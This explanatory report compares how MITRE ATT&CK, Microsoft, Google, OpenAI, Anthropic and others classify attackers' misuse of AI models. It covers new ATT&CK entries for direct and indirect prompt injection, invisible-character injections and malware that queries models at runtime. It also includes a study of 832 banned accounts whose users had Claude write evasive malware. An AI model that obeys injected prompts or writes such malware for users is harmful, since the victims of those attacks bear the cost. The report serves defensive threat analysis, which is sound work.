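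### How ATT&CK took in the use of AI

MITRE added ATT&CK's first entry on attackers' use of AI in April 2024, two months after Microsoft published its labels. It named the entry Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) and put it under Obtain Capabilities, a technique that also covers acquiring malware, exploits and stolen certificates. The entry mentions reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering and payloads as possible uses of a model, so it covered most of what Microsoft had divided among nine labels.

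"Obtaining" is an odd word for a chatbot because anyone can get one by signing up, whereas buying an exploit is a distinct act that takes money and contacts. All five groups Microsoft described had obtained a chatbot, so the entry would have applied equally to each. Analysts could record what the attackers did next under ATT&CK's ordinary entries, but those did not show that a model had helped.

Version 18, released in October 2025, did not change this. Its biggest changes concerned defence, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains. MITRE replaced the old notes on detecting each technique with "detection strategies", which contain more specific "analytics". MITRE also openly asked how much ATT&CK should cover beyond obtaining AI.

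The question is hard because ATT&CK sorts attackers by what they do. A phishing email counts as phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) summarises MITRE's approach: AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but doesn't change the underlying actions. Applied strictly, this approach would leave ATT&CK with hardly any entries on AI. It would then have no way to show that attackers' work had changed, which many of its users wanted to know.

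In version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE distinguished attacks on AI from attacks that use AI in two different ways. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* contains the full definitions.

Query Public AI Services (T1682) is defined by the tool the attacker uses. It covers attackers who query a public AI service to choose targets, learn who works at an organisation and what technology it uses, find contact details, or collect embarrassing information for extortion. ATT&CK already had an entry for searching open websites, and MITRE distinguishes the new one by the model's ability to gather, combine and analyse public information at scale. The difference is real when a model reads hundreds of pages and returns a list of targets, but slight when an attacker asks for a single email address.

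Generate Content (T1683) covers making text, audio, images or video for deception, whether the attacker does the work in-house, pays someone else or uses AI. One sub-technique covers written material, including phishing lures, fake job advertisements and translation into the target's language. The other covers audio-visual material, such as forged identity documents and altered voices in live calls. A forged letter typed by hand also counts, so a rise in reports of Generate Content would not show that attackers were using AI more.

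MITRE's Generate Content entry excludes malicious code and scripts, and refers readers to Develop Capabilities and the 2024 entry on obtaining AI for those. Help with scripts was the only thing that all five threat groups Microsoft described had wanted from language models. Two years later, ATT&CK still had no specific entry for asking a model to write code, although it had one for asking a model about a target.

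Other parts of version 19 mention AI in passing. A new Social Engineering technique refers to voice calls that use AI. An entry on invisible Unicode characters, which computers can still read, notes that some attackers use them to hide prompt injections in emails and documents.

A recent ATT&CK entry may describe older conduct. Under T1682, MITRE's example of Kimsuky, which Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, cites a Microsoft post of 14 February 2024. MITRE's reference gives a retrieval date of 11 March 2024, but the entry dates from 25 March 2026. MITRE therefore knew about the behaviour for two years before giving it a technique of its own, and anyone who dates trends by when entries appear in ATT&CK will place this one about that much too late.

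MITRE also used only part of what Microsoft had reported. T1682 does not list Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites or Salmon Typhoon's questions about intelligence agencies, though both are in the same post. MITRE doesn't explain why, but it may have left these out because T1682 is defined as finding and understanding people or organisations to attack, and neither group's questions had an obvious victim. If so, T1682 avoids the main fault of "LLM-informed reconnaissance", which classified general curiosity as a stage of an attack.

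### The additions of October 2026

Version 20 followed on 13 October 2026. Its release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026), announce "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", which looks like the same distinction between attacks on AI and attacks that use it. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks grew from 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in April's version 19 (MITRE's *Updates*, 2026) to 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in version 20.

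Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study aid for security exams, counts nine additions, which matches the difference. They include Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), both under the execution tactic, and Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), under stealth, which has two sub-techniques. Two existing techniques, Stage Capabilities and Disable or Modify Tools, each gain a sub-technique. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, also mentions the removal of data by AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which let a program log in without a second check. If those two are separate techniques, they bring the total to nine.

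Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI, assuming that MITRE uses the term as it does in ATLAS. Direct injection is less clear, because the ATLAS definition includes people who misuse a model they have legitimate access to. Its placement under execution suggests an attack on AI, because execution in ATT&CK means running malicious code on a victim's system, and a fraudster who persuades a chatbot to write a scam email has not done that.

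The removal of data by AI agents could be an attack that uses AI or an attack on AI, since the agent might belong to the attacker or might be the victim's own assistant, following a hidden prompt to send files out. Anti-Automation Evasion isn't obviously about AI. Its place under stealth suggests that it covers hiding from automated analysis. UAC-0099's planted prompt might belong there, but so might older tricks for fooling scanners, which involve no AI. The theft of app-specific passwords has nothing to do with AI.

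None of the techniques that Rees and 三村 name describes orchestration, the use of a model to choose, order and carry out the stages of an attack. Data theft by an agent would be one stage at most. MITRE did record an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, the subject of Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, but as a campaign, ATT&CK's term for a particular set of intrusions. If Guru and colleagues are right that orchestration is what set apart an AI-driven espionage campaign of 2025, the lack of a technique for it is a serious gap.

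With the two prompt-injection entries, ATT&CK now also covers some attacks on AI, which are ATLAS's subject. An analyst who finds that a poisoned document has misled a company's AI assistant can record the incident under either catalogue, so two organisations could describe the same incident correctly and not find each other's reports.

### From the 2024 labels to MITRE's entries

Microsoft said in 2024 that it was working with MITRE to add its nine labels to one of the catalogues. None of the labels has an entry under its own name, so the table gives the nearest equivalent to each. An analyst could add T1588.007 to any row to record that the attacker had obtained an AI tool.

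| 2024 label | Nearest entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Partial: covers questions about possible victims, but hardly general research |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Develop Capabilities (T1587) | Poor: covers tools for an attack, while many of the scripts were routine |
| LLM-aided development | Develop Capabilities (T1587) | Good, though the entry doesn't show that a model helped |
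| LLM-supported social engineering | Generate Content (T1683) | Good for drafting and translating lures |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Obtain Capabilities: Vulnerabilities (T1588.006) | Partial: covers learning about known flaws better than finding new ones |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Develop Capabilities: Malware (T1587.001) | Partial: the entry covers payloads together with all other malware |
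| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | The tactic of stealth, or Disable or Modify Tools (T1685) | Poor: these cover evading detection, not asking how to |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Several entries, such as Multi-Factor Authentication Interception (T1111) | Poor: no single entry covers both login checks and CAPTCHAs |
| LLM-advised resource development | The tactic of resource development | Poor: the match is with a whole tactic, and planning has no entry |

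The crosswalk removes some of the overlap in Microsoft's list. An analyst who could not decide between scripting, development and payload crafting can put most malicious code under Develop Capabilities. But the merged entry no longer distinguishes a few lines of code that sort files from a complete piece of malware, and by itself it does not show whether a model was involved.

Four of Microsoft's nine labels fit ATT&CK poorly. Evasion and security bypass fit poorly because ATT&CK's entries describe what an attacker does to a victim, while Microsoft's labels describe what an attacker asks a model for. For example, Crimson Sandstorm tried to learn how to disable antivirus software through Windows settings. The nearest technique is Disable or Modify Tools, but an analyst who used it would record an act that Microsoft never reported. The group may have tried the method on a victim, found that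 it didn't work, or never used it.

The same example shows how a revision of ATT&CK can change where old evidence belongs. In version 19, MITRE split its defence evasion tactic into stealth (staying unnoticed) and defence impairment (damaging the defences). Microsoft's definition of "anomaly detection evasion" is about blending in, so it belongs with stealth, one of the largest tactics, with 31 techniques in Rees's matrix. But Microsoft's only example of the label is about switching off antivirus software, which belongs with impairment.

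ATLAS has no good match for the two labels that Microsoft left out of its appendix, either. Its Generate Malicious Commands technique comes close to "refined operational command techniques", but it is mainly about programs that get their commands from a model, whereas in the two Chinese groups people asked the model themselves. Generate Content covers translating a lure for a victim to read, but not translating technical papers for the spies' own use, which is what Salmon Typhoon wanted.

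The fraudster in the earlier invented case made four requests. Asking which employees of a Dutch logistics firm approve invoices is a clear case of T1682. The email in the name of a haulage supplier is written content under T1683. The script that copies saved passwords from a browser goes under Develop Capabilities. ATT&CK also has an entry for stealing passwords from browsers, but that happens on the victim's computer, and the AI provider has seen only the repair of a tool that could do it. Sorting the captured logins by how much access they give has no good entry, though it may be the most incriminating request because it implies that the theft has already succeeded.

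### Who can see the questions

ATT&CK usually explains how to detect each technique. For T1682, MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026) offers little guidance. It says that much of the activity happens "outside the visibility of the target organization" and suggests looking for related stages instead, such as the attacker's first attempt to gain access. Detection strategies are supposed to include analytics since version 18, but the analytic in this one only repeats that advice.

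MITRE also says the technique is hard to prevent because it happens outside a company's defences and controls. It recommends defences that do not rely on "atomic indicators", meaning single traces such as an IP address. Bianco gave similar advice in 2013.

Older reconnaissance methods such as network scanning send traffic to the target company's machines, where a firewall can log it. An attacker who asks a chatbot for the name of the person who approves invoices sends nothing to the company. If the model searches the web, the company's website may record a visit, but it will come from the AI service. Often the first thing the company could notice is the phishing email that follows this research.

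MITRE doesn't say who else might see the activity, but by elimination the AI provider is probably in the best position to see it. The provider receives the question, along with whatever the same account asked before and afterwards, and can in principle act before the email is written. T1682 also covers only "publicly accessible" AI services, which must have someone running them. It excludes attackers who put the same questions to an open model on a private computer, where no provider sees the questions.

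The provider can't tell from the question alone who is asking, because the question is dual-use. A salesperson for accounting software might also want to know who approves a logistics firm's invoices. Resellers make the person asking even harder to identify, since the provider may see only the reseller's account. The logistics firm can see that the email is fraudulent but doesn't know which chatbot, if any, supplied the name.

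For the other roles, more of the evidence reaches the victim. LAMEHUG runs on the victim's computer, so the victim's network can record a connection to Hugging Face, while the model's host receives the prompts. In the SesameOp case, Microsoft's responders found the backdoor on the victim's network, and OpenAI then disabled the account. OpenAI might not have noticed the account on its own, because an account used as a mailbox makes only a few API calls and doesn't stand out. When a model operates an attack, the victim sees the scans and logins, and the provider sees the instructions behind them if the model runs on its servers.

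ATT&CK covers little of the part of this evidence that AI providers hold. The data types MITRE revised for version 20 include process creation, file access and network traffic, which organisations collect to protect their own systems. ATLAS comes closer with AI Telemetry Logging, which PromptRiskDB lists among the defences against direct prompt injection. An AI provider looking for T1682 would need much the same logs, but it would be searching them on behalf of a logistics firm that may not be its customer.

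## Classifying misuse by goal, attack stage or prompt

ATT&CK and Microsoft's labels both sort misuse by what the user does, such as researching a target or writing malware. Other organisations sort the same conduct by the user's goal, the stage an attack has reached, the operation it belongs to, the wording of the request or the traces a model leaves in its output. Depending on the method, one fraudster might count as one case, three stages or forty prompts, and nobody can convert one of those numbers into another.

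### Goals and methods

Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google made an early attempt to sort misuse by goal in *Generative AI Misuse* (2024). They gathered 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and their own keyword search. Two of them read each report separately, noted the methods involved and settled disagreements by discussion.

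The taxonomy separates what each user wanted (the goal) from how the user went about it (the tactic). Ten of the tactics exploit what a model can do, and the rest attack the model itself. Most of the ten involve fake people or fake evidence. A call in President Biden's cloned voice counts as impersonation, because it acts in a real person's name. An altered photograph that shows detained Indian wrestlers smiling counts as appropriated likeness, because the image is static. A crowd of invented people defending the United Arab Emirates on social media counts as sockpuppeting.

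| Goal | Tactics recorded | Share | Most common tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 66 | 26.5% | Impersonation (20) |
| Making money from products or services | 51 | 20.5% | Scaling and amplification (14) |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | Impersonation (22) |
| Research, including tests of a model's security | 37 | 14.9% | Prompt injection (11) |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | Sexual images made without consent (8) |
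| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% | Scaling and amplification (2) |
| Eight other goals | 31 | 12.4% | Varies |

The paper calls these percentages shares of cases, but the counts add up to 249 because one case can involve several tactics. A campaign that combined fake personas, a cloned voice and forged documents would count three times.

Sorting misuse by goal shows that one method can serve different ends. Impersonation, for example, was about as common in fraud as in political manipulation. Sorting by goal also covers conduct that a catalogue of intrusions would leave out, such as mass-produced books on Amazon or imitations of dead children's voices. Some of this conduct broke no AI company's rules, and most of it took little technical skill. Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on models outside research: a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures for any model trained on them, and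 an uncensored chatbot.

The scheme is much weaker on hacking. Cyberattacks account for only three of the 249 entries (1.2%), although Microsoft and OpenAI described five state hacking groups using language models within the same period. The low share mostly reflects what reached the news, since a journalist can report a fake video that thousands have seen but not a private chat in which someone debugs malware. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably under-represents covert uses, such as disguising malicious code. None of their ten tactics covers writing code either.

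AI companies still classify misuse by goal, now using their own investigations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) divides cases from December 2025 to August 2026 into seven "harm areas", which include cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, and scams and fraud. Such categories help a company decide which specialists should handle a case. But someone has to infer the goal first, and Marchal and colleagues describe their own inferences as educated guesses.

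### Stages of an attack

Google's threat analysts mostly classify misuse by the stage of an attack at which the model helped. In early 2025, according to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*, they saw attackers using AI mainly to speed up ordinary work. By that November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) was describing malware in active use that used a model to change its behaviour while running.

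Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) gives examples from several attack stages. During reconnaissance, attackers asked for the structure of finance, security and personnel departments at large companies. One wanted the exact make and model of a target's computer, and photographs of the target using it. For vulnerability research, the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them.

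Classifying misuse by attack stage helps defenders prepare for what usually comes next. It doesn't show how common misuse is at each stage, because the report describes selected examples and gives no totals. The stage can also be hard to tell from a request. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers most often use models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting, and a request to fix an error message could come at any point in an attack.

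Some misuse falls outside the attack stages. Google lists influence operations separately because they need no break-in, and it also has separate headings for attackers' use of resold model access and for attacks on AI software. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, could fit several stages. It sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which replies with where to tap or swipe. Early reports described it using these replies to stay installed, but its operators can supply other goals. Google therefore discusses it as an example of autonomy.

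Google now also uses the word "stage" for levels of autonomy. According to *Google*, an article in The Hill (Mancini, 2026), the company's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5" in November 2026. At that level, AI models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. A reader could easily mistake "Stage 5" for the fifth step of an intrusion.

A provider may also see only some of an attack's stages. Cybersecurity Dive, summarising Google's September 2026 report, describes a group linked to China that used a tool to switch between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. If the group did its research with one model and wrote its malware with another, each company would have a misleading picture of which stages the group used AI for.

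### Whole operations

OpenAI organises its reports by case, meaning one operation and the accounts behind it. The contents page of *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) lists operations under names such as "Trolling Stone" and "Fish Food". OpenAI also treats scams as cases, and its June 2025 report includes a Cambodian task scam (a kind of fake online job) and deceptive employment schemes alongside hacking and influence cases.

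OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two campaigns that probably originated in China. For each, it covers who the actor seems to be, how the actor used ChatGPT and how the operation worked on social media. In the campaign OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", the users asked for comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, code to automate logins to social media accounts, and help polishing their work reports.

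Those requests might have come separately from a cartoonist, a programmer and an office worker, but together they looked like the work of a business. One of the reports explained how to build believable Facebook accounts and hide their coordination from the platform. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Using the case as the unit of classification keeps this context. OpenAI needs it because, as the company noted in October 2025, a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent.

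A case can also include evidence from outside the model. The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", attacked American trade and technology policy. OpenAI linked it to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. Those accounts did not appear to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a classification of prompts could not have included them. OpenAI identified them separately, and linked them to the campaign partly because they repeatedly interacted with and amplified accounts that had posted such text.

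OpenAI then rated the campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads. It placed "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, meaning the campaign stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading further. Neither ATT&CK nor a list of attack stages has an equivalent measure of reach, although for propaganda the size of the audience matters more than the technique.

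But cases are poor units for counting. OpenAI doesn't give the number of accounts in either campaign, and a lone user would count the same as an office full of people. Deciding where one case ends also takes judgement. An account in "Tech and Tariffs" had shared images that also appeared in an operation OpenAI exposed in 2025, but the company considered this too little evidence to connect the two. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, again covers a single operation, which promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. Readers learn a lot about each case but can't tell how typical it is.

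### Shared frameworks for influence and fraud

Case reports would be easier to compare if they used common names for what influence operators and fraudsters do. DISARM, an open framework modelled on ATT&CK, provides such names for influence operations. It lists the tactics and techniques of disinformation campaigns, such as creating fake accounts and personas, and possible responses to them. An analyst could use it to compare "Data Center Bandwagon" with a campaign that another company found, but OpenAI's June report doesn't use DISARM's labels.

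In May 2025, Sundar wrote in *Fight Fraud with Threat-Informed Defense* that nobody had listed the techniques of financial fraud as thoroughly as ATT&CK lists those of network intruders. MITRE released such a catalogue, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3), in April 2026. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron (2026) explain in *Fraud Fighters Unite with MITRE F3* that a bank's fraud analysts see one part of a crime and its cyber defenders see another, so neither can easily piece together what happened.

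Positive Technologies' *MITRE Introduces the Fight Fraud Framework* (2026) lists seven tactics in F3: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, defence evasion, positioning, execution and monetisation. Positioning and monetisation are the main additions to ATT&CK. Positioning covers what a fraudster does after getting in, and monetisation matters because a fraudster with access to an account still has to turn it into money.

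The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says F3 focuses initially on financial fraud as banks experience it. This makes it less useful to an AI provider, which may see someone drafting a scam but will rarely see the bank transfer. *FIST* (2025) proposes a separate fraud framework that concentrates on social engineering, an earlier part of the crime and the one where a language model is most likely to help. The paper argues that ATT&CK does not fully capture the social engineering in real fraud.

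### Prompts as indicators

The security researcher Thomas Roccia wants defenders to exchange prompts, which are much smaller units than cases. In *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), which the AI Incident Database reproduces, he complained that a threat report from Anthropic contained no prompts for other analysts to look for. ("IOCs" are indicators of compromise.) He has since promoted the term "indicators of prompt compromise" for patterns in a prompt that suggest someone is abusing a model.

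Anvilogic's *When Chat Becomes Compromise* (2025) summarises his four categories:

- attempts to manipulate the model, such as prompt injection
- use of its normal functions for malicious ends
- suspicious patterns, such as a reused template or hidden characters
- abnormal outputs, such as leaked passwords

The list covers both attacks on models and attacks that use them, which MITRE tries to separate. It also includes outputs, which are not prompts.

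Defenders can already share these indicators. Roccia's PromptIntel service collects adversarial prompts, and a connector for Filigran's threat intelligence software imports each one as an indicator that matches its exact text. Such an indicator belongs at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid, with file hashes, because an attacker can avoid the match by changing one word, and the reworded prompt will probably work just as well. The security blog dogesec calls exact matching "brittle" and prefers to share rules.

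Roccia's tool, NOVA, uses such rules. They can match keywords, compare the meaning of a prompt with a description, or have another language model judge the prompt. A rule about meaning is harder to evade because the attacker has to change the request or at least disguise it. In principle, this moves the indicator towards the top of the pyramid.

Broader prompt-matching rules also match more innocent people. Because Anthropic had not published the prompts in its cases, Roccia guessed at them with help from AI models and wrote rules to match his guesses. For a recruitment scam, one guessed prompt was "Rewrite this job posting to appear professional and native English." Someone in any personnel department might type that. Another guessed prompt was a request to improve "this scam email", which would be much easier to flag, but a careful fraudster would leave out the word "scam".

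A long prompt that someone uses repeatedly, like the one with the misspelt opening instruction in the earlier fraud example, is a better indicator. The attacker has to discover what gives the prompt away before fixing it, as with the misplaced space in Bianco's scanning tool. Publishing the prompt could remove that small obstacle, because attackers may read the same lists as defenders. A provider may therefore get more use from such a prompt by keeping it private, even though the scheme relies on sharing.

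Prompts inside malware are harder to change because a program that queries a model while it runs, as LAMEHUG does, often carries its prompts in its own code. SentinelLABS's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* describes searching malware for prompts and API keys. SentinelLABS's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* reports that a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service for checking suspicious files, yielded more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys. Many of these samples may not be malicious, so the researchers also used language models to judge the intent of the prompts they found. This turned up "MalTerminal", which may be the earliest known malware of its kind.

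To change a prompt in such a program, the attacker has to alter the file and distribute it again, which puts the prompt around the middle of the pyramid. Attackers can design the program to reduce this work. PROMPTSPY's main prompt is written into it, but it receives its goal separately, and its operators can replace its Gemini keys remotely without reinstalling anything.

### Traces of AI authorship

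An analyst can sometimes tell, without seeing any prompts, that a model helped to write a piece of malware. Microsoft found green tick and red cross emojis marking successful requests and errors in code from Coral Sleet, the North Korean group in its March 2026 report. The code also had conversational comments, including "For now, we will just report that manual start is needed". Other signs include long names that restate the obvious, several names for the same thing and more layers of structure than the program needs.

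Google found similar traces in an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password get past two-factor login. The script was full of explanations suitable for a student and gave the flaw a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google had "high confidence" that the attackers had used a model, but did not think it was Google's own Gemini. Another program, CANFAIL, contained useless code, probably to hide the program's purpose, and comments explaining that this code was not used.

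These traces are valuable because an investigator can find them in the file itself, without the AI provider's logs, even if the attacker used an open model on a private computer. But the investigator can't identify the model or the person from them, and can learn little about how much of the work the model did. They aren't evidence of malice either, since honest programmers use the same tools and their code contains the same traces.

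They are also easy to remove, because an attacker can delete every comment and emoji with a short script or ask the model to leave them out. Bianco placed artefacts in the middle of his pyramid, but these belong near the bottom once an attacker knows that defenders look for them. A count of malware with such traces would therefore miss the more careful attackers, and a fall in the count might mean only that attackers had started removing them.

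### One job applicant under each scheme

Suppose a man using an invented identity applies for a remote programming job at a Danish payments company. He gives a model the job advertisement, asks which skills the job requires, and has the model write a matching CV that lists employers he never worked for. The company hires him. Five months later, from the same account, he asks the model for a "backup tool" that copies customer records to an outside server every night. The model writes the program, and he runs it on the company's network.

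| Scheme | The advertisement and CV | The malware |
|---|---|---|
| Marchal and colleagues | Sockpuppeting, and perhaps falsification; goal: fraud | No close tactic; goal: fraud or cyberattack |
| Google's stages | Reconnaissance, then social engineering | Malware development |
| OpenAI's cases | Part of a deceptive employment scheme | Part of the same case, if investigators connect them |
| ATT&CK, for comparison | Generate Content | Develop Capabilities: Malware |
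| DISARM | Nothing, as he isn't trying to influence the public | Nothing |
| F3 | Resource development, then initial access | Probably execution, then monetisation if he sells the records |
| Prompt indicators | Nothing worth sharing | Perhaps a match, if a rule sees through "backup tool" |
| Traces of AI authorship | Perhaps a CV that reads like many others | Emoji markers in one file |

OpenAI's approach treats this as one case, Google's treats it as examples at three attack stages, and an analyst looking for traces has one suspicious file. Small changes to the story would also change some labels. If the man had taken a real person's name and used a face-swapping program in the interview, Marchal and colleagues' scheme would classify the case as impersonation. F3, which was designed for bank fraud, fits a fake employee only loosely.

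Several schemes classify the CV as misuse, but an analyst can apply that label only if they already know that the applicant is a fraud. The request for the program is more suspicious, although a company could make the same request to back up its customer records.

Of these schemes, only OpenAI's is designed to keep the two requests together, and it depends on someone noticing that they are related. That is easy here because both came from the same account. If he had used a different company's model for the program, the first provider would have had only a CV it had no reason to examine closely, the second a request for a backup tool from someone it knew nothing about, and the payments company a malicious file with green ticks in it.

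## What mapping 832 banned accounts showed

Case reports don't show how common each kind of misuse is, and Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". A study the company published on 3 June 2026 came closer to an overall count. Guru and colleagues matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK and gave each account a risk score to see which kinds of conduct were associated with the highest-risk users.

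### From accounts to techniques

Anthropic banned the 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking the parts of its usage policy that deal with hacking. Its automated safeguards and threat intelligence team had found them. Anthropic investigated and banned other accounts in that period too, but the researchers chose these because they knew enough about each to map what the user had done.

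For each account, they wrote a summary of the activity, picked out the tactics, techniques and procedures it described, and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK, then the current version. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics. About 99% fell under the part of ATT&CK that covers company networks, and the rest under the part on mobile phones. The results appear in an interactive chart called the LLM ATT&CK Navigator.

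An "observation" seems to mean that a technique appeared in an account, however often the user asked for it. The accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 distinct techniques, so there are probably few repeats. If repeats aren't counted, a user who spent months refining malware counts the same for that technique as one who asked for it once.

The study treats each account as a separate actor, although one person may hold several. A Russian-speaking malware developer reported by OpenAI opened a new account for each conversation, so the study would have counted him as many actors with a few techniques each. It might also have left him out entirely if no single account held enough detail.

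The mapping also counts a technique both when a user had Claude write code for it and when Claude carried it out as an agent, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of security incidents that used most of the same data. A provider would want to separate these cases, and combining them makes some figures hard to interpret. For example, 55.9% of the accounts fell under Data from Local System, which Guru and colleagues describe as harvesting data from compromised computers. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026), in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection*, take the same figure to mean data from the attackers' own systems. The first reading fits ATT&CK better, since the entry describes something intruders do to a victim. But a user who only asked for a program that collects files may never have run it on anyone's computer.

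A single piece of malware can involve several techniques, because ATT&CK has separate entries for disguising code, hiding inside another program, switching off antivirus software, collecting files and sending them out. A median of 16 techniques therefore need not mean a long campaign, although Guru and colleagues suggest that five years ago such breadth might have pointed to a well-resourced operation. Choosing well-documented accounts probably raised the median too, because a user who asked two questions and left would rarely qualify.

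It is also hard to know how consistently the researchers assigned the entries, because the study doesn't describe a check by a second reader like the one Marchal and colleagues used. ATT&CK's definitions are far more detailed than those of Microsoft's labels, which should help, but ATT&CK also has hundreds more entries that a reader could confuse with each other.

### What the users wanted

Most of the users wanted help with building tools and hiding them.

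| Activity | ATT&CK entry | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Developing capabilities of any kind | T1587 | 69% (574 accounts) |
| Writing malware, a sub-technique of the entry above | T1587.001 | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | T1027 | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | T1005 | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling defences | T1562 | 54.9% |
| Injecting code into a legitimate program | T1055 | 30.3% |
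| Lateral movement, or moving from one machine to others in a network | A tactic with several techniques | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Defence evasion was the most common tactic and appeared in 84.4% of the accounts. For instance, users asked for ways to encode malware so that scanners would not recognise it, or to produce many variants of the same file.

Help with work inside a victim's network was much rarer. Lateral movement made up 0.7% of all observations, and fewer than 12 users got help with remote services such as SSH, which is used to control another computer over a network. The researchers also found relatively few attacks on cloud systems or on Active Directory, the Microsoft software that many companies use to manage logins, although both are common in real intrusions.

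Guru and colleagues infer that attackers use models more to prepare attacks than to carry them out. This is plausible and agrees with what Microsoft reported in March 2026, but the figures also depend on what Anthropic's safeguards catch. A request for malware that evades antivirus software is a more obvious target for safeguards than a request for a polite email to an accounts department. The study therefore can't show whether attackers use Claude more often to write malware or phishing emails.

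The figures also depend on which version of ATT&CK is used. Version 19 split the study's largest category, defence evasion, in two and added the entry for querying public AI services. Anyone who repeats the study with a newer version will have to remap the old accounts before comparing the results.

### How the risk score works

The researchers call their score the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three components.

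| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, how skilled the user seems, what threat intelligence shows, and what the user does to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the harm, and which interface the user chose |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences |

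In ARiES, "vulnerability" refers to what the attacker can get from the model, whereas in most risk formulas it refers to a weakness in the victim's defences. The highest-scoring interfaces are the API, which lets programs send requests to Claude, and agentic coding tools such as Claude Code, which can run commands and edit files. Both make it easier to automate an attack.

The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact on the assumption that an attack needs all three, so if any one is zero, the risk is zero. ARiES adds its components instead, because Guru and colleagues wanted the score to remain meaningful when one component was absent or unclear. They defend this choice with two cases.

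In the first case, a beginner experimenting with an agentic coding tool accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread between computers by itself. The beginner intends no harm, so the threat is zero. In the second, someone with clearly malicious intent uses Claude to develop working malware, but there is no sign yet that anyone has deployed it, so the impact is zero. Multiplication would score both cases zero, although a provider would want to know about either.

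The table applies both formulas to these cases, using invented numbers. It calculates the product as 100 × (Threat ÷ 35) × (Vulnerability ÷ 35) × (Impact ÷ 30) to put it on the same scale as the sum.

| Case | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an accidental exploit | 0 | 30 | 21 | 51 | 0 |
| The same beginner, with a little Threat | 2 | 30 | 21 | 53 | 3 |
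| Malware developer with no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| The same developer, with some potential Impact | 28 | 28 | 6 | 62 | 13 |
| User with middling scores on everything | 18 | 18 | 15 | 51 | 13 |

The two cases slightly overstate the problem with multiplication. Intent is only one part of Threat, so even a harmless beginner might get a point or two for other reasons. Impact includes potential consequences, so working malware would presumably score something before it had a victim. The second and fourth rows allow for this, and their products are above zero but still very low. A weaker form of the argument therefore holds, which is that multiplication can give a serious case a very low score because one component is small.

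Addition has its own drawback, because very different users can get the same score. In the last row, the middling user gets 51 points, the same as the beginner with the accidental exploit. The middling user may be a criminal who needs investigating, while the beginner has mainly exposed a gap in the model's safeguards. An analyst has to look at the components to tell them apart.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It measures how concerning a case is. The study uses it both to decide which cases an investigator should read first and to support claims about how dangerous attackers are becoming. The first use is reasonable, but the score is less suited to the second.

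### What went with a high score

The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and no other technique predicted a high score nearly as well.

Five techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample: using remote services, logging in with valid accounts, copying stored passwords from a computer, packaging collected data, and installing a web shell, a program that lets an intruder send commands to a web server. Very common activities, such as evading defences and writing targeted phishing emails, were about as frequent among the lowest-risk accounts as among the highest. Guru and colleagues conclude that the users who got the most help from AI stood out by using it for hands-on work inside a victim's network.

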